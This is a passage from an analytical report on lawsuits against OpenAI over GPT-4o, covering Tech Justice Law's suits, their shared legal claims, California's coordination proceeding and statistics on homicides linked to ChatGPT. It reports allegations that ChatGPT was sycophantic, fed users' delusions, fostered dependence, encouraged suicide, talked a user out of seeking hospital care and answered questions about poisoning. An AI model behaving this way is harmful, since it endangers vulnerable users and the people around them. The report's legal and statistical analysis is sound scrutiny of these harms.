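If the logs are as described, the cases establish that people planning violence do consult ChatGPT and that at least some of them get answers. The cases also show which safeguards to test. A filter for direct threats might miss a frightened wife, a delusional son and a teenager writing horror stories, each for a different reason.

The list may also matter in court, because earlier cases can be evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen later ones. It gives Gates limited help, though, because only the Readfield and Florida State killings had happened when his wife allegedly began her research in July 2025, and OpenAI may not have known that ChatGPT was connected to either. The Las Vegas bombing is better evidence, even though it was not a homicide, because police had publicly described the bomber's use of ChatGPT in January 2025.

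The count cannot show that ChatGPT makes people more likely to kill. More than a billion people use it every week, and in a group that large some will kill whatever software they use. The United Nations estimates that there are more than five homicides a year for every 100,000 people in the world. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users committed only one homicide a year per 100,000 people, a billion users would still commit 10,000 a year. If only one in a hundred of those killers had asked ChatGPT something about the crime, there would be 100 such cases a year, compared with the table's seven fatal incidents in 18 months.

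That comparison does not show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If, in the same example, it made its users 1% more likely to kill, it would cause another 100 deaths a year, far more than the 18 in the table, and nobody would notice them among the world's hundreds of thousands of homicides. It might equally prevent 100 deaths by calming people down, and those would be even harder to detect because prevented killings aren't recorded. A count of seven or ten is consistent with all of these possibilities.

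To separate them, researchers would need a comparison group, such as people with similar histories of illness and violence who did not use a chatbot. Search engines offer a rougher comparison. Killers have used them to look up poisons and weapons for more than two decades, and the boy in Acton allegedly used both the internet and ChatGPT, but journalists do not keep a count of homicides linked to Google. OpenAI relies on the same comparison when it says that what ChatGPT told Ikner was available "broadly across public sources on the internet" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The comparison fits factual questions much better than it fits Soelberg's delusions.

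The count also depends heavily on who finds the chats. Soelberg posted his online, and James Gates found his wife's note. If she had thrown it away, the case might never have come to light. In Readfield, the connection emerged from court testimony. The AI Incident Database gave that killing a much higher number than the later one in Greenwich, which is *Incident 1204*. If the database numbers cases in the order it receives them, its editors learned of Readfield long after Greenwich. That would explain how an earlier Tom's Guide article, *ChatGPT reportedly linked to first murder*, could describe Greenwich as the first.

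Police now know to look for ChatGPT logs, so the number of known cases will probably rise even if the number of killings does not. It will also rise because more people use ChatGPT, which makes a killer in 2026 more likely to have an account than one in 2023.

OpenAI has much better data than any journalist. It made more than 200 referrals to police in three months of 2026, which suggests that chats about planned violence are far more common than the publicised attacks. It could randomly sample these chats and publish how often ChatGPT refused, how often it gave useful help and how often staff noticed. Researchers could test whether the replies changed what people did by comparing users just before and just after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Killings are too rare to show a difference, but threats and police referrals might be common enough.

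## Tech Justice Law's lawsuits over GPT-4o

The Gates suit is one of 16 that Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit legal organisation in Washington, DC, has filed against OpenAI with other lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen in California's state courts before October 2026, when the organisation filed the Gates complaint and three others, by Garrett Works, by Mariah Hill and on behalf of Mathias Habib. The dozen earlier suits concern harm to people who used ChatGPT themselves, whereas Gates's alleged injury came through somebody else's account. His lawyers can still reuse much of the work done for the earlier suits.

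### A small organisation with larger partners

Meetali Jain founded and runs Tech Justice Law. According to its *Meet Our Team* page, she represented detainees at Guantanamo Bay early in her career and began working on disinformation and other harms of technology in 2017. Sarah Kay Wiley, the managing director, came from an advertising watchdog and specialises in how technology companies make money, which is useful for arguing that OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold people's attention. Tiffany Gillis Brown, the litigation counsel, co-led a working group on AI in the civil rights division of the US Justice Department. The team has seven members, including a communications consultant and a legal fellow who finished law school in May 2026.

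The organisation still called itself the Tech Justice Law Project when it amended Jacob Irwin's complaint in December 2025, but it had dropped "Project" from its name by June 2026. Idealist's listing, *Tech Justice Law Project*, describes the organisation's mission as ensuring that law and policy "are fit for the digital age".

It is unclear who funds this work. Tech Justice Law's team page lists no donors, and American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names. Its partner firms may well cover much of the cost, since firms that represent injured people usually pay the expenses of a case and take a share of any award.

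Tech Justice Law's main partner is the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm founded in 2021 to sue over social media's effects on young people. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in one of the 2025 suits, and Susman Godfrey joined them in one from 2026. Tech Justice Law has also worked with a Yale Law School clinic and with an institute at Temple University. Laura Bingham, who directs the Temple institute, is secretary of Tech Justice Law's board.

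### From the Raine family to Gates

In autumn 2024, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed the *Garcia* case against Character.AI on behalf of a mother, Megan Garcia. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. In summer 2025, Tech Justice Law began preparing a suit against OpenAI that built on the same research, and brought in Edelson.

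Their clients were Matthew and Maria Raine. The couple's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson (2026). The Raines sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August, alleging wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

One of their allegations is also useful to Gates. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that OpenAI allegedly had technology to block users who requested copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI can hardly argue that it lacked the technology to stop a conversation. It could still have had good reasons for the choice, since a request for copyrighted text is easier to recognise than a person's state of mind, and a suicidal user may be worse off if the chatbot suddenly stops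 answering. The second reason is much weaker when someone asks how to hide poison from another person.

Tech Justice Law left the Raine case within 12 weeks of filing it. Its lawyers disclosed this in a court document dated 14 November 2025. They gave no reason, but said they had taken part in every aspect of preparing the original complaint. Edelson kept the case and later brought most of the known homicide-related suits, including those for Suzanne Adams's estate and the Tumbler Ridge families.

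On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits alleging wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and product liability (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). Families of people who died by suicide brought four of the suits, and three people who blamed ChatGPT for their own delusions brought the rest. Tech Justice Law Project lists debt, damaged careers and involuntary commitment to hospital among the consequences for these three. It says one of them, Irwin, spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025 and lost his home.

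Two of the four suits that followed were about medical advice. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. In the other suit, Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleges that ChatGPT used his faith and trust to talk him out of going to hospital while he was developing blood clots in both lungs, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*.

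| Suit | Filed | Harm alleged | Court where filed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 2025 | Suicide of a son, 16 | San Francisco | Coordinated; Tech Justice Law has left |
| Shamblin | November 2025 | Suicide of a son, 23 | Los Angeles | Coordinated |
| Lacey | November 2025 | Suicide of a son, 17 | San Francisco | Coordinated |
| Enneking | November 2025 | Suicide of an adult son | San Francisco | Coordinated |
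| Fox | November 2025 | Suicide of a husband, 48 | Los Angeles | Coordinated |
| Madden | November 2025 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles | Coordinated |
| Brooks | November 2025 | Delusions | Los Angeles | Coordinated |
| Irwin | November 2025 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | San Francisco | Coordinated |
| Turner-Scott | May 2026 | Fatal overdose of a son | San Francisco | Joining unconfirmed |
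| Carrier | June 2026 | Suicide of her child | San Francisco | Joining unconfirmed |
| Lines | June 2026 | Suicide attempt | California state court | Joining unconfirmed |
| Winters | July 2026 | Near-fatal blood clots | San Francisco | Joining unconfirmed |
| Gates | October or November 2026 | Poisoning by his wife | San Francisco | Expected to join |

The first 12 rows are probably the dozen that Bernard and Hendrix count. In all of them, the person ChatGPT allegedly misled is also the person who died or fell ill. In Gates's suit they are different people, so it tests how far Tech Justice Law's approach extends.

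### The shared complaint

The 2025 suits blame the same features of the same product. When the lawyers asked to put the cases before one judge, they listed a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, heightened sycophancy, a habit of prolonging conversations, and round-the-clock availability. They argued that OpenAI chose these features to make people psychologically dependent.

The suits also make largely the same legal claims. Irwin brings five: strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Under that law, a court can stop an unfair business practice or make a company return money, but it can't award damages for an injury. The families of people who died also sue for wrongful death.

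In the four November suits over suicides, the plaintiffs also plead negligence per se. Under this rule, a court can presume that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. The families cite California's ban on deliberately helping or encouraging someone to die by suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the manslaughter law. The families do not need a criminal conviction to make this argument, but they must show that OpenAI broke the law. A ban on deliberately encouraging suicide is hard to apply to a company that did not know the conversation was taking place.

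All of this rests on allegations about how OpenAI launched GPT-4o. In its account of the Fox suit, Tech Justice Law claims that OpenAI and Altman circumvented safety testing, deliberately weakened protections around suicide and self-harm, and had acknowledged a strategy of releasing poorly tested products to see what happened. These allegations matter mostly to the negligence claims and to any request for punitive damages. For strict liability, the plaintiffs have to prove that the design was defective, regardless of how long OpenAI tested it.

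The dates make it harder to blame a hurried launch for the harm. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but the lawyers place the deaths and injuries in the first eight cases in or after April 2025. By then OpenAI had been changing the model for 11 months, and that April it extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a subscriber's past chats. A plaintiff who blames the launch therefore has to show that the original fault survived the updates. It might be easier to argue that OpenAI had nearly a year of evidence from real users and should have found the problem, however long it tested the model before launch.

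Altman is a defendant in all eight suits of 2025 and in the Turner-Scott, Carrier, Winters and Gates suits. If the plaintiffs find evidence that he personally cut the testing short, all of them can use it, which is one reason to give the same account in each complaint. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) also lists ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors as defendants, as the Raine suit does. California lets plaintiffs use such placeholders until they learn who was responsible. They can then often add the real person even if the deadline for suing has passed.

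Most plaintiffs want money and a change to ChatGPT. Kristie Carrier seeks an order requiring a range of safeguards by default, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026). The default matters because a person in a crisis is unlikely to look for a safety setting. But OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so a judge will want evidence that the current models still need such an order, which the plaintiffs' evidence about 2024 and 2025 won't provide.

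OpenAI could use the similarity of the complaints to suggest that lawyers have fitted very different lives to one script. Tech Justice Law has not always been careful to keep the cases separate. Its page on the Fox suit, which concerns the death of Joe Ceccanti, reports that "Hannah's case" has joined the coordinated proceeding, a sentence evidently copied from the page about Hannah Madden. But the complaints should also look alike if the plaintiffs are right about GPT-4o's design, which can be checked by comparing the chat logs.

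### What OpenAI and outside lawyers have answered

OpenAI's public replies to these suits are short and mostly avoid the allegations. On the day the Raines sued, the company published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve and said its priority was to avoid making "a hard moment worse". When Nelson's parents sued, a spokesperson called his death heartbreaking and said the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The spokesperson added that ChatGPT does not replace medical or mental health care.

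That reply is reasonable if the demand is for new safeguards, but it is a poor answer to a claim for damages, because withdrawing a product doesn't help someone it has already injured. The point about medical care is stronger, since an adult who follows a chatbot's advice over a doctor's bears some responsibility. But Winters accuses ChatGPT of steering him away from the doctor, which is the opposite of what a user would expect from a product that is no substitute for one.

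Law firms outside the cases have mostly described the plaintiffs' strategy without criticizing it. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treats Shamblin as a novel use of product liability law and advises developers to watch how courts respond. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says plaintiffs are reframing "bad outputs" as allegations about how the AI is built.

That observation leads to an objection, though K&L Gates does not press it. If a plaintiff can turn any harmful sentence into a design defect by blaming the system that produced it, the legal protection for speech would mean very little for software that produces text. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas it expresses.

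Tech Justice Law argues that treating AI products as constitutionally protected speech ignores how automated persuasion can undermine "freedom of thought itself". It also starts from the broader principle that conduct which would be illegal or dangerous in a person should not escape the law because software carried it out. That principle is in tension with the lead claim in these suits, which is strict liability for a defective product. Strict liability applies to makers of goods, whereas a person who gives terrible advice is liable, if at all, for being careless or meaning harm. If a court compared ChatGPT with a human adviser, as the principle suggests, the negligence claims would fit better than the product defect claims.

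The plaintiffs can plead both and let the judge choose. They have a practical reason to prefer the comparison with goods, because under it they would not have to prove what anyone at OpenAI knew about a particular user.

### A plaintiff who was not the user

Several parts of the shared complaint don't work when the injured person is not the user. The laws on assisted suicide are irrelevant to Gates's case. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. A subscriber may be able to cite the subscription fee, but Gates would have to rely on other losses, such as the income he says he has lost. If his nine causes of action include Irwin's five, his lawyers have added four more, presumably to fill some of these gaps.

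The user's role is also different in the Gates suit. In the earlier suits, the user is the person whom ChatGPT flattered, isolated and harmed, and the lawyers ask the jury to sympathise with them. Gates's lawyers tell a similar story about his wife up to the point where she allegedly began planning to poison him. They say ChatGPT fed her delusions, so in principle she could bring a suit much like Irwin's. But she would be an unlikely client for the same lawyers, because Gates needs a jury to believe that ChatGPT changed his wife's mind and that she then tried to kill him, and she has every reason to deny the attempt.

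Gates also asks for a system that detects plans against particular people, because safeguards for a vulnerable user, such as a helpline or a suggestion to take a break, would do little for the person the user is angry with. Such a system would have to analyse intimate conversations, and Tech Justice Law's other clients object to how OpenAI handles those. Michael Lines alleges that the company used his private details to keep him hooked. The two demands are compatible if OpenAI may use such details to protect people but not to hold their attention. A judge would have to write that distinction into an order, and OpenAI would have to apply it to software that processes the same text for both purposes.

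Gates has some advantages over the earlier plaintiffs. OpenAI cannot accuse him of misusing ChatGPT or ignoring its warnings, and he has no history of mental illness that could otherwise explain what happened. In the suicide cases, both sides will probably argue at length about the users' state of mind before they used ChatGPT. The same dispute will come up in Gates's case, but it will concern his wife's state of mind.

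### How the coordinated proceeding works

California uses a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding when similar suits are pending in different counties. The ChatGPT cases are in proceeding number 5431. One judge handles all the suits and can rule on shared questions once. Each plaintiff still keeps their own lawsuit and lawyers, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone.

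On 14 November 2025 the lawyers for the seven November plaintiffs asked the court to coordinate their suits with the Raine case, which Edelson was handling by then. They estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would mean questioning at least 20 people from OpenAI, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If the lawyers in each case questioned the same 20 OpenAI people separately, that would take 160 sessions. The lawyers also warned that different judges might reach opposite conclusions on the same legal point, and told the court they were looking into dozens of other potential claims.

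In December the Judicial Council, which makes the rules for California's courts, assigned a judge to decide whether the cases belonged together, according to Arnold & Porter. The judge, Stephen Murphy, heard arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the request to group them on 3 February. He recommended that the cases be heard in San Francisco, and chose the state appeal court there to review any rulings. By then four more plaintiffs, including the bank acting for Adams's estate, had given notice that their suits might belong in the group, which brought the total to 12.

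Murphy declined to include a thirteenth suit, by Taylor Rose Knowlton. According to the Superior Court of California's order, her case appeared in a spreadsheet the lawyers had emailed to the court, but nobody had shown the judge that they had given proper notice of it. He left the matter to the next judge.

His job ended with that decision, and a second judge, the coordination trial judge, takes over the cases. Later suits join through a request to that judge, and the parties have ten days to give notice of any objection. Some plaintiffs signal early that they want to be included. One plaintiff, named Hebert, filed a suit as a related action, according to the news site Tech Observer, and alleges that OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide in the summer of 2025.

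The trial judge normally begins with questions common to all the cases, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product under California law. The judge can also decide which internal documents OpenAI must hand over, how to protect private chats, and whether an expert's method is sound enough to present to a jury. The plaintiffs expect OpenAI to challenge most of the complaints on the same grounds, including free speech. If the judge accepts one of those defences, that ruling could end the same claim in a dozen cases at once. OpenAI supported coordination, perhaps partly for that reason.

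The judge can then choose a few cases for test trials, which lawyers call bellwethers. California has no fixed method for choosing them, but often each side proposes some cases and the judge picks a set that seems representative, so that the verdicts give both sides an idea of what the rest are worth. Here the plaintiffs would probably propose the case of a teenager with a damaging chat log, and OpenAI that of an adult with a long history of illness. The jury verdict against Meta and YouTube that a judge upheld in June 2026 came from a test trial in a similar California proceeding. Such a verdict does not normally decide the other cases, but it can push a company to settle. In their request, the lawyers listed settlement among the likely benefits.

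A ruling about GPT-4o in general can't establish what it wrote to a particular person, whether that person would have come to harm anyway, or how much money would compensate for the harm. When only such questions remain, the judge can send all or part of a case back to its original court. A California coordination judge can also hold the trials, unlike the judge in the equivalent federal procedure, which covers only the stages before trial.

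Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* announced the coordination without naming a trial judge. In May, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still described the group as the 12 cases in Murphy's order. No one has since reported a trial judge, a timetable, a choice of test cases or a later order on evidence. Murphy paused all the cases until a trial judge was appointed, and state rules require that judge to hold a first conference within 30 days. The pause has probably ended, but the published accounts do not confirm it.

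Gates is not known to have joined the coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects all four of its October cases to join. The judge will probably agree, since the bank's suit is already included and also concerns a victim who never used ChatGPT. The lawyers' request for coordination also relied on a California appeal ruling about breast implants. That court approved grouping some 600 suits over different designs from different manufacturers, and said the judge handling them could later separate any case with unusual features.

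Joining would give Gates access to evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o, which he would struggle to gather alone. But he would have to wait his turn, and lawyers in the suicide cases would do much of the arguing on questions that affect him. The shared evidence would also be less useful if GPT-5 wrote the worst of the replies to his wife.

His case is unlikely to be chosen for an early test trial, because the plaintiffs would rather begin with a death that nobody disputes than with a poisoning that prosecutors could not prove. OpenAI might propose his case for that same reason, but it would then have to defend the alleged replies about poison before the first jury to hear any of these claims.
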